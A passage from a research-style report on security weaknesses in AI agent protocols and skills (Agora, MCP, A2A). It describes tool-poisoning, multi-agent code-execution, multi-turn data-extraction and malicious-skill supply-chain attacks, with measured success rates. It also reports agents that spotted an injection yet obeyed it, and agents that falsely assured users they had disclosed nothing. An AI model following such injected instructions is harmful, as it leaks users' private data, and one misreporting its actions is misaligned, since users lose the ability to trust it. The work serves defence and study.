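Bertoni, Giallorenzo and Peressotti (2026), in *Type-Based Enforcement of Non-Interference for Choreographic Programming*, return to type checking but apply it to the whole interaction at once, whereas Bijani's rules check one role's clause at a time. The interaction is written as a choreography, a single program that describes what every participant does. A compiler then produces a separate program for each participant.

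Their main example is password recovery. A requester sends an email address to a service, which looks for a matching account. If it finds one, it instructs a mailer to send a reset link and replies to the requester that it has sent an email. If not, it replies that the user is unknown. The reply reveals whether the account exists, which is an implicit flow like the one in the protein protocol.

To catch it, the type system keeps a *program-counter label*, written pc, that records how secret the conditions leading to the current step are. It starts as public and rises to secret when the program branches on a secret. For a message that stores the value of an expression e in the recipient's variable x, the rule is:

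level(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ level(x)

The expression a ⊔ b gives the lowest level that is at least as secret as both a and b, and ⊑ means "is no more secret than". The pc is secret inside the branch on the account check, and the requester's variable is public, so the checker rejects both replies, even though their text contains nothing secret. It would reject the laboratory's reply in the same way.

The password service can easily fix this by sending the same message, "check your inbox", after the branch has ended, when pc is public again. Only the message to the mailer stays inside the branch, and the type system allows it if the mailer's copy of the address has a secret label. This works because the requester doesn't need to know whether the account exists. But the protein researcher wants the information that the laboratory is hiding, so no rewording of the reply would satisfy both of them.

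Bertoni and colleagues prove that a well-typed choreography satisfies noninterference, meaning that if two runs start with the same public data and both finish, they end with the same public data, even if their secrets differ. The proof covers procedures that call themselves, which are common in protocols that repeat. An algorithm works out which combinations of labels make each procedure safe to call. The programmer does not have to write these down, but someone must still decide which data is secret.

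Several of the gaps in security-typed LCC remain. The theorem does not cover runs that never finish, and it assumes that communication channels are private and that local functions have no hidden leaks. The attacker in this model sees only the final values of public variables, so the model does not cover leaks through timing or message sizes. The type system also lacks declassification, which Bertoni and colleagues leave for future work, along with machine-checked proofs and integration into existing choreographic languages.

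On an open network, the guarantee also depends on what the other participants run. The compiler preserves noninterference in the programs it produces, but a stranger who takes the mailer's role could run a different program and tell the requester which addresses have accounts.

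## What changes when a language model interprets the instructions?

A language model can follow a protocol written only in prose. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) designed the Agora system around this ability in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. Their main concern was cost. Agents that communicate in natural language can discuss anything, but their operators must pay for a model to process every message. Conventional programs are far cheaper to run, but a programmer must write one for each kind of exchange. In Agora, agents can start in natural language and then use programs written by their own models for frequent exchanges.

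### From a document to a routine

Agora's protocols are plain-text protocol documents. Each one contains everything an agent needs in order to take part, so the published text of an existing internet standard would usually qualify too. An agent that wants to use a protocol sends a message with three parts:

- the document's *hash*, a short code computed from its text
- the body of the message, in the format that the document sets out
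- one or more addresses where the receiver can download the document

The receiver then proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up the hash. If it already has a routine for this protocol, meaning a program that handles its messages, it can run the routine without calling the model.
2. If it doesn't have the document, it downloads a copy, computes the copy's hash and compares the result with the hash in the message. If they match, it stores the document.
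3. It can reject the protocol. Otherwise, its model reads the document and works out a reply, using the agent's tools and databases where necessary.
4. If messages in this protocol keep arriving, the model can write a routine to handle later ones.

When a routine fails unexpectedly, the agents can go back to natural language.

In the first demonstration, an agent that managed bookings for guided tours of London got forecasts from a weather service's agent so that it could warn its user when a booked date was likely to be wet. The two agents first exchanged ordinary sentences, at an average cost of $0.020 per exchange. They then negotiated a protocol in which the request gives a location and a date, and the reply gives the temperature, the precipitation and one of four weather conditions. Each agent's model wrote a routine for its own side. The negotiation and the routines together cost $0.043,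 so the protocol saved money from its third use. In a demonstration with 100 agents and 1,000 requests, the total cost was $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone.

A fixed format can also limit what an agent discloses. The weather request has no field for a customer's name, which a model writing free text might include. Marro and colleagues describe a similar benefit for an agent that can accept structured queries from outsiders without revealing how its database works. These benefits depend on the document requiring no more information than the task needs, but on an open network, a stranger may have written it.

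### What the hash establishes

Any change to a document changes its hash, so the receiver can compare hashes to confirm that it has the text the sender referred to. The copy can come from anywhere, and no central body has to assign names to protocols.

A harmful document can also match its hash, because a remote author can compute the correct hash for a malicious document as easily as for an honest one. Suppose the protein researcher wrote a protocol document that instructed laboratories, in plain English, to reply only if the two proteins combine. The hash would match, and a laboratory's agent that followed the document would reveal the same secret as before.

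The hash also can't be used to check the routine, a new program that the receiver's model writes after reading the document. In the weather demonstration, each agent wrote its routine independently. Agora has no step to prove that a routine does what the document describes. A mistaken routine could, for example, return a database field that the document doesn't mention. In proof-carrying code, by contrast, the proof applies to the exact program that the receiver will run.

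The hash check has two weaknesses. Marro and colleagues include it in their account of the implementation, but their formal specification lists only the download, so an agent could follow the specification without comparing hashes. The specification also uses SHA-1, an old hash function. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

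### Documents that spread between strangers

Two agents that have never interacted can use a document that other agents negotiated. In the 100-agent demonstration, agents shared documents through three databases. After three exchanges with the same server about the same kind of task, an agent's model looked for a suitable document among those the server supported or in a database. If it still had none after five exchanges, it negotiated a new one and submitted it to its database. After every ten requests, one of the databases copied its documents to its neighbours.

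No person reviewed these documents. Marro and colleagues stress that the weather agents completed their entire exchange without human intervention, and they present this as an advantage because it saves programmers' time. In the larger network, the model checked whether a document suited the task, but not whether it was safe to follow.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) notes that Agora's agents can negotiate and reuse documents without a central authority. Without one, nobody is responsible for reviewing documents or withdrawing harmful ones.

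Agora is still a research design. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (August 2025), which compares language-model agents with classic multi-agent systems, described proposals like Agora as being at a very early stage and said they might not gain wide acceptance. Two other protocols, MCP and A2A, have much more industry support.

### Where outside text enters through MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. When the project announced a new version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One user can account for many downloads, so this is not a count of users.

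The Model Context Protocol (MCP) follows the agent loop that Costa and colleagues describe. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool server supplies each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model chooses a tool, and the agent's client program sends that tool's name and inputs back to the server. The server's author writes the descriptions and results that the model reads. The author's text can also reach the model through error messages, which the specification recommends passing on so that the model can correct its request.

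The server can change its tools after a user installs them. *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, points out that no standard mechanism checks that the description a model reads is still the one a person reviewed at installation. Agora's hash allows this check for its documents.

MCP relies on trust and consent instead. Its security principles (Model Context Protocol, 2025) describe tools as arbitrary code execution and treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Applications must also obtain the user's consent before calling any tool. But MCP itself cannot enforce these principles, according to a passage of the specification quoted in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, a personal web page about this weakness.

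The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A client agent first downloads the remote agent's *agent card*, a document that gives its identity, skills and address. The remote side makes these claims about itself, and signing the card is optional. The client then logs in and sends a task. The remote agent can pause the task to ask for more information any number of times before it returns a result. The card, the questions and the result can all bring outside text to the client's model. The client cannot see what the remote agent does with the data, because A2A hides each agent's reasoning and tools from the others by design.

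Companies can use the two protocols together. In a typical setup, according to Lotfi and colleagues, an agent queries a company's internal databases through MCP and passes subtasks to other organisations through A2A. The agent may then have access to private records, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out, a combination Willison warns about.

### Why checks for formal protocols no longer apply directly

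Bijani's type checker depends on a protocol that lists every message, recipient and condition, and on an interpreter that carries out exactly those steps. A language model agent that reads protocol documents has no such protocol or interpreter.

Prose leaves the steps open to interpretation. Lotfi and colleagues note that a single sentence in a specification can combine a precondition, a requirement and a data type, with nothing in its grammar to separate them. Even a correctly formatted message can be ambiguous, and Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to book a flight to Springfield that doesn't specify which Springfield. Their paper, *Beyond Message Passing*, reviewed 18 agent protocols and found that most offer little help in verifying that two agents understand a message in the same way.

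OpenKnowledge's interpreter treated message contents as values to store or compare, but a language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions. A sentence in a reply can therefore act as a new protocol step, which no one could have found by checking the document in advance.

The model's next action may also depend on anything it has read, including a secret. A type checker must identify which condition controls which message, but here there may be no written condition to examine. *Contemporary Agent Technology* says developers trade the predictability of a formal system for the model's emergent and sometimes unpredictable behaviour.

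Translating the prose into a formal description and checking that description can recover some of that predictability. Lotfi and colleagues did this for A2A. Using language models, with human checks between stages, they extracted 929 statements from the specification. They condensed these into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. A state machine lists the states an interaction can be in and the events that move it from one to another. They then searched their state machine for sequences of permitted steps that violate a security goal, and found eleven weaknesses that persist even when every participant obeys the specification.

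The formal step made a large difference. When Lotfi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find flaws in the specification without it, the model proposed nine across two runs, and all nine failed verification. Their method reached a precision of 73.3% against expert review, so about a quarter of its findings were wrong. It also needed people to check the intermediate results, so an agent could not easily repeat it for every document it downloads. A short document like the weather protocol would take less work, but the translation could still contain mistakes.

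Routines are easier to check because they are ordinary code. An owner could run an information-flow check on a routine before the agent uses it, if someone has labelled the data. Agora does not require this check, and the check would not cover messages that the model handles itself.

### Four protocols compared

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, compared MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives agents cryptographic identities. They adapted a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and identified twelve weaknesses, four for each stage of a protocol's life:

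| Stage | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Creation | Weak identity checks; unprotected registration files; name collisions; no basic security policy |
| Operation | No proof of who supplied a component; poor control over data exchange; excessive privileges; no limits on use |
| Update | Old credentials that still work; returns to vulnerable versions; unverified updates; uncontrolled changes in dependencies |

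For each weakness in each protocol, they rated the likelihood of an attack (L) and its impact (I) from 1 to 3. The risk is the product:

R = L × I

A product of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. A weakness with medium likelihood and high impact therefore scores 2 × 3 = 6, which is high.

MCP and Agora had high overall risk in operation, while A2A's was moderate and ANP's was mixed. Agora's risk was also high during updates, because outdated or forged documents can spread through the network. According to Anbiaee and colleagues, Agora's design assumes a cooperative environment and has no explicit threat model. This is consistent with Marro and colleagues' demonstrations, which examined cost and scale and included no hostile agents.

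The ratings are expert judgements that Anbiaee and colleagues based on specifications and design documents, because the protocols were too new for data on real incidents. Some are open to dispute. For example, they consider forged document updates likely in Agora because it has no end-to-end signatures. Agora's hash check would catch an altered copy of a known document, but not a new malicious document with its own hash. They also write that MCP agents share their whole context with tools. Under the MCP specification, however, the client sends only the tool's name and inputs, so the exposure depends on what the model puts in those inputs.

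Anbiaee and colleagues found no earlier security analysis of Agora, and they based their own on reasoning about its architecture. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues for using agents to connect otherwise closed services. It lists security vulnerabilities and unpredictable behaviour among the challenges and calls for security by design. No published experiment appears to have tested Agora against a hostile remote author.

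### Running a tool from the wrong provider

Anbiaee and colleagues did test one of the twelve weaknesses in MCP, the lack of proof of who supplied a tool. In their scenario, a financial institution's assistant has to authorise a payment with a tool from an approved provider. A malicious server offers a tool with the same name, and the client must choose between them. The test counted how often the client called the malicious server while the approved one was available:

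| How the client chooses | Condition | Wrong provider, out of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| First match | Approved server listed first | 0 |
| First match | Malicious server listed first | 100 |
| Best match to the request | Approved tool's description fits better | 0 |
| Best match to the request | Malicious tool's description fits better | 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Identical descriptions | 52 |

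The first-match results were the same whether the order came from a fixed configuration or from file names in a registry. Each wrong choice causes a leak as well as a failed payment, because the client sends the authorisation request to the attacker's server.

The results of 0 and 100 follow from the rules, since a fixed rule gives the same result every time, and 52 is about what a coin toss would give. The test therefore proves that the ambiguity exists, but it cannot show how often commercial clients call the wrong server. That depends on how they choose between tools and how often names collide.

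MCP's maintainers have since addressed name collisions. The earlier specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), recommended unique tool names within a server but gave no advice about collisions between servers. The July 2026 version recommends that clients distinguish tools that share a name, for example by adding a server identifier to each name, and warns them not to rely on the name a server gives itself. Clients don't have to follow this advice, and those that do must still work out which server the owner approved. Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool to its provider with cryptographic signatures or certificates. A valid signature would establish who supplied a tool, but a signed description could still contain instructions the owner would never have approved.

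## Can a remote agent or tool server make an agent hand over private data?

A tool server can obtain private data even if the agent never calls its tool. A hostile agent can obtain data by asking questions, and a web page can lead a team of agents to run code that sends the data out. Researchers have demonstrated all three attacks on their own test systems, and experiments published in 2026 measured how often similar attacks work on newer models.

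### One server's description, another server's data

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent that used two tool servers. One was trusted and let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to an attacker and offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

A model reads the descriptions from all its servers together, so text from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools. The attacker used a description to instruct the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the chat history, which the agent had already read through the trusted server. When the agent next sent a message, the trusted server delivered the history to the attacker, and the malicious server took no part in the transfer. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the messages because the agent handled them in readable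 form. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped either, because the attack depended on the server's description, not its code.

The user had two chances to notice the attack. At installation, the server showed a harmless description, then switched to the malicious one the second time it started. The client program did not report the change. Later, Cursor, the code editor that ran the agent, asked the user to confirm the outgoing message. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting, but the user had to scroll right to see the chat history.

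In a second experiment, the attacker needed no malicious server and only had to know the user's number and send a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent read the message while listing recent chats and then leaked the user's contacts, again through WhatsApp. Invariant Labs found this version slightly harder to carry out. One explanation it offers is that models may learn in training to give a tool's results less authority than its description.

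Invariant sells security software for agents, and its post gives no success rates, so the post shows only that these leaks can happen. Six days earlier, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) had introduced the name *tool poisoning* for attacks that use tool descriptions in this way. Later that month, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described a version that stays inactive until the user types a common phrase, then makes the model forward the whole conversation to the attacker. The trigger could also be the appearance of something valuable, such as an access key.

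### When agents trust each other's reports

Many systems divide a task among several agents. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, might ask one agent to read files, another to browse the web and a third to run code. It chooses each step based on the reports they send back. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) found that an attacker can exploit these reports. In their experiments, all the agents were benign and belonged to the user, and the attacker had written only a web page or a file.

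In the simplest case, a user asks to see the contents of a file. The file contains malicious code and a false error message that the file must be run before anyone can read it. The file-reading agent returns this text as its result. The orchestrator treats it as an ordinary technical problem and tells the code-running agent to run the file.

Triedman and colleagues describe a run as a trace of actions, in which each action's output helps to determine which agent acts next. If d′ is the hostile document and Aₙ the agent that reads it, a hijacked run has this form:

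A₁ → … → Aₙ reads d′ → actions the attacker has chosen

Everything before d′ is normal. Afterwards, the attacker's request looks like a colleague's report, which makes this another case of the confused deputy.

The experiments covered three open-source frameworks for building such systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In the main test, a web page led the agents to download and run a script that would give the attacker control of the computer. The table shows how often they tried to run it:

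| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports averages of 45% to 64% for these results, but its averages for AutoGen and MetaGPT are lower than the means of the rates in the table. For Magentic-One, the paper reports 58%, but the mean is 67%.

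Older prompt injections succeeded only 0% or 1% of the time on the same systems. GPT-4o also never ran the malicious code when a user directly asked it to. A model's refusals therefore did not protect the multi-agent system it was part of. In one CrewAI run, the agents recognised that running the file could be unsafe, worked out a way to read it safely, and then ran it anyway.

Triedman and colleagues tested data theft only on CrewAI, the only one of the three frameworks that could draw on additional data sources. The hostile text told the agents to compile a profile of the user, including their name, email address and social security number, and to send it out using a downloaded script. The attack relied on the agents' ordinary ability to run code and use the network. Depending on the models, it succeeded in 23% to 65% of runs when the text was in a local file and in 3% to 27% when it was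 on a web page. On average, it worked more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with the weaker GPT-4o mini. Triedman and colleagues think this is because a more capable orchestrator completes long chains of steps more reliably.

The percentages are dated because all four models are several generations old. The two Gemini models ran malicious code in about 40% of trials when the user asked them to, so some of the attack's success reflects weak refusals that later training may have corrected. The underlying problem has more to do with the design of these systems than with any model, because an orchestrator has to act on other agents' reports, and those reports can include text from outsiders without identifying its source.

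### What a conversation adds

A hostile agent can adjust its attack after every reply, whereas a web page or file has to contain the whole attack in advance. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this over A2A. In the test, a user's financial assistant sent questions about market news to a remote research assistant that the attacker controlled.

In the first test, the user looked at an investment portfolio and then asked for a briefing on the AI market. The financial assistant delegated the briefing to the research assistant, which first asked a series of harmless-looking questions, as A2A allows. In its replies, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its system instructions, its tools and the formats they accept, and its entire conversation with the user. The research assistant then supplied the briefing the user had asked for.

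Spreading the attack over several turns helps the attacker because each question can be small enough to seem like part of the task. The attacker can also use one answer to choose the next question, much as the adversary in Bijani's probing attacks learns from a sequence of decisions. Both agents keep the earlier turns in memory, so a request that would look odd at the start can seem to follow from what came before. A typical chat application shows only the final response, so the user doesn't see the exchange between the agents.

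In the second test, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered. This attack required knowledge of the financial assistant's tools, which the first test had shown how to obtain.

Unit 42 had not seen either attack used outside its own tests, and it attributes the problem to trust between agents, not to a flaw in A2A. It reports no success rates. It also argues that MCP servers are less suited to such attacks because they typically run fixed code and do not remember earlier calls, but a malicious author could put a language model and a memory behind an ordinary tool.

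Refusing every question from an outside agent is impractical because some are legitimate. *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark in which a service provider's agent talks to a user's assistant, sorts its privacy attacks by how relevant the requested data is to the task. About 36% target data that is useful for the task, which the assistant should share only in a less specific form. Another 29% target data that is related to the task but should stay private, and 34% target unrelated data.

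### How newer models respond

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports the largest test of malicious tool servers, run in July 2026 across 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attacks. In each run, an agent with access to a planted secret was connected to one legitimate server and one malicious one, then given a harmless request. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a result (22.9%).

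"Succeeded" covers several outcomes, and only some of them were thefts:

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's web server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% |
| The attacker's web server received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent made a tool call the attacker wanted, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% |

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in about 2.8% of all scored runs, which probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the runs without a request, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but was not programmed to pass anything on. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290, the agent only read the secret file, which is a step towards a leak.

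Failure rates differed much more between models than between frameworks. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 1.9%. The rate was 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 14.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Newer models were not always safer, since Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the instruction.

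Nine of the twelve frameworks had rates between 23% and 26%, including CrewAI at 26.1%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which stopped the attacks that imitated a legitimate tool. None of the twelve checked tool descriptions for suspicious content. Shaikh and Montaruli made five disclosures of their findings to four vendors, who rejected all five.

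Their attack texts were fixed before the test, but people who can try again after a failure are harder to resist. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

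These rates count single attempts. Across the competition, participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though 99.5% of their attempts failed. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker often would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The results do not cover a remote agent that attacks over several turns, like Unit 42's.

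Models have improved since then. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn, fewer than 1% of attacks taken from the competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

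Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then used AI agents to search for new attacks. With up to 320 attempts per scenario, their strongest attacker succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, and in 90 to 99 against each of the other six models. Success depended heavily on the attacker's ability. Within 150 attempts, three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Argon, while Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios when attacking a copy of itself.

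These results don't estimate how often data would leak in practice, because the conditions favoured the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, and the goal was a harmless but unrelated tool call, which should be less likely to trigger a refusal than data theft. In a smaller comparison with those defences on and a different attacker, 6 of 80 attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded. The results do show that it is unsafe to assume a rate below 1% against known attacks will hold against new ones.

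Better models also help less when an attack does not depend on persuading them. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of malicious tools on web pages, compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three later models. The later models called the malicious tool less often in several attacks that relied on the tool's description. One average fell from 74% to 59% and another from 35% to 17%. In two attacks that relied on the tool's presence, the later models' averages were still 94% and 100%.

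### Private data, outside text and a way out

The thefts in these demonstrations all fit the combination that Willison warns about, which he calls the lethal trifecta. If the combination explains them, removing any one part should prevent the theft. The table applies that test to each case:

| Case | Without the private data | Without the outside text | Without the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, malicious server | No leak, but the agent cannot read chats | No leak, and the user loses only a trivial tool | No leak, but the agent cannot send messages |
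| WhatsApp, planted message | No leak, but the agent cannot read contacts or chats | No leak, but the agent cannot read incoming messages | No leak, but the agent cannot send messages |
| CrewAI, user profile | No theft, but the attacker's code can still run | No theft and no hostile code | No theft, but the attacker's code can still run |
| Unit 42, questions | The user's conversation is safe, but the tool list can still leak | No leak, but the agent cannot use the partner's answers | No leak, but the agent cannot consult the partner |
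| Unit 42, share purchase | The purchase can still happen | No purchase | The purchase can still happen |

The test works for theft, though applying it usually means giving up something the user wanted. Uninstalling the fact-of-the-day server is the exception, because the user loses little. The test does not cover the share purchase or hostile code that deletes or alters files, because an attacker can make those changes without learning anything. An owner who removes only the private data or the way to send it out is therefore still exposed to unwanted changes.

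A narrower restriction can sometimes keep the agent useful. For example, if the WhatsApp agent could message only the user's existing contacts, the malicious server could not have redirected messages to a stranger's number. But the rule would fail if the attacker was already a contact.

Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers found this kind of weakness, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these weaknesses, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. GitHub's official tool server supplied all three parts of the combination, because it could read public bug reports, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes. An attacker could write instructions in a bug report, and the agent could then copy private material into a proposal that outsiders could read. Willison's examples are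 researchers' findings, so they show that real products were vulnerable but not that anyone lost data.

Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a Slack tool server, originally from Anthropic, that an agent could use to post messages to a private channel. Slack automatically fetches a preview of any link in a message, so an agent could leak data to an outside server by posting a link that contained it. Developers may not know to block this route, because posting to a private channel looks like an internal action.

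An agent can also disclose a fact by choosing which page to open. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of agents that use web browsers, gives the example of an agent that reveals its user's subscription plan by opening the help guide for that plan. This is an implicit flow, like the reply from Bijani's protein laboratory. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in the study that leaked information, the agent's final response assured the user that it had disclosed no personal details or account information.

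## What happens when agents install instructions and code from public sources?

Users install skills on purpose, which gives a stranger's text more influence over the agent than a sentence hidden in a web page would have. According to The Hacker News (2026), an agent gives an installed skill roughly the same authority as the user's own prompt. The agent also keeps the skill after finishing the task, so the skill's author can influence later work.

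### What an installation hands over

A skill's main file describes a task and can point to other files, which the agent opens only when it needs them. A *plugin* packages skills with other components, such as scripts and settings for tool servers. OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published a common format for plugins in August 2026, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026).

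Users find skills and plugins through marketplaces. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), an article about a flaw in plugin installation, describes a marketplace as a catalogue that lists where the agent can fetch each plugin. The location is often a repository in Git, a system that stores every version of a project's files. The plugin's author usually controls the repository and can change its contents after the marketplace has listed it. Red Hat (2026) describes the installation process for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as one in which nothing verifies updates. A user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever the repository contains at that moment.

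The plugin then works with the user's own permissions. According to Red Hat, none of its components run in a sandbox. A skill can invoke a command, the command can call a script, and the script can contact a tool server, but the user agreed only to the installation. Other products add some isolation. *Codex Plugins*, a guide to OpenAI's coding agent by the small security vendor Firmis, says that plugins there run in sandboxed containers. Even so, a plugin can offer a tool with the same name as an ordinary system command and receive the calls the agent meant for that command. The sandbox protects the computer but not the data in those calls.

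Some instructions remain after the user removes the plugin that added them. Coding agents read a standing instruction file at the start of each session, and Firmis warns that a plugin needs to write to that file only once to influence every later session. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes malware that edits an agent's settings so that the malware runs whenever a session begins. Uninstalling the malicious package doesn't undo the edit because the settings are stored outside it. A change to one file can therefore let an attacker steal data created after the plugin was installed.

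### The AIR skill: a link whose content changed

In June 2026, the security company AIR published an experiment in which reviewers approved a harmless skill and AIR supplied the harmful instructions later. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR wrote the skill, which used Google's design tool Stitch to design landing pages for marketers and other non-technical users.

Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious code in the skill's text. The skill told the agent to consult linked documentation, treat it as authoritative, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool. The only thing wrong was the link, which led to a site that belonged to AIR instead of Google.

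At first, the site showed Google's real documentation. AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository that had 156 skills and about 36,000 GitHub stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, because the scanners examined the submitted files and not the page behind the link. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent each user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker's script could have read any file the agent could access.

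Comparing hashes, as Agora does with protocol documents, would not have revealed the change, because the skill's own text, and therefore its hash, stayed the same. A reviewer would also have had to check the linked page each time an agent was about to read it. Anthropic's documentation includes a similar warning about skills that fetch outside pages, according to The Hacker News.

AIR reported that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The evidence for its various claims is uneven:

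| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A public marketplace accepted the skill | Hoppe traced the submission and review on GitHub, and the file was still public in September |
| The scanners do not examine linked pages | The Hacker News reports that others have demonstrated this independently |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts | AIR's own count |
| AIR could have taken full control of every one of them | AIR's own claim |

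AIR counted agents by the email addresses that the script returned. This is a better measure than downloads because it counts only agents that followed the new instructions. However, nobody outside the company has confirmed the total, and AIR has a commercial interest in the result. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, reports that AIR sells a product that checks skills, plugins and tool servers for malicious instructions. The same caution applies to a later claim in AIR's *Plugin4Shell* that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents.

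A link can become dangerous even if the skill's author meant no harm. Programmers often use placeholder web addresses in examples, some of which anyone can register. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the company Manifold Security found such addresses in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. The sites redirected some visitors to scams.

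### The Zenity findings: copied skills that turned malicious

A criminal campaign the following month also relied on changing content after people had begun to trust it, but this time the attacker changed the skills themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how the attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and offered them under a similar name on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel.

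| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's entire repository |
| 5 July | Installs of the copied skills first appear on skills.sh; their text is still harmless |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds harmful setup instructions to the skills |
| 30 July | The attacker adds code that starts the malware automatically when Paperclip is installed |
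| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories, within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. If the agent needed to install or start Paperclip, they directed it to a separate setup document, which contained an instruction to run a program from the attacker's server. The skills also referred to one another, so an agent that started with a harmless one could still reach the setup document.

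The program searched for credentials in 127 places on a Mac or Unix computer and 108 on a Windows computer. Its targets included cloud and database credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, and the configuration files of AI coding tools. It combined the contents with details of the computer and sent everything to the attacker. In information-flow analysis, the credential files were the sources and a single web request was the sink, and the agent had permission to use both.

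The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. Outside researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days and appeared on their registry's trending list. Security companies have run automated scans of PyPI packages for years, which may explain some of the difference.

### What 1.7 million installs measure

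By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the copied Paperclip skills. Zenity stresses that this is not a count of people. Vercel records installs, so one person who installs a skill on several machines can be counted several times, and the total combines installs of every skill in the family.

The install counts appear to include a lot of double counting. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs, and the six trending skills averaged almost as many, with 46,600 in total. Later, several skills each had nearly 300,000. The counts would be this similar if most users installed the whole set at once. In that case, the 1.7 million installs would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set, by a smaller number of people.

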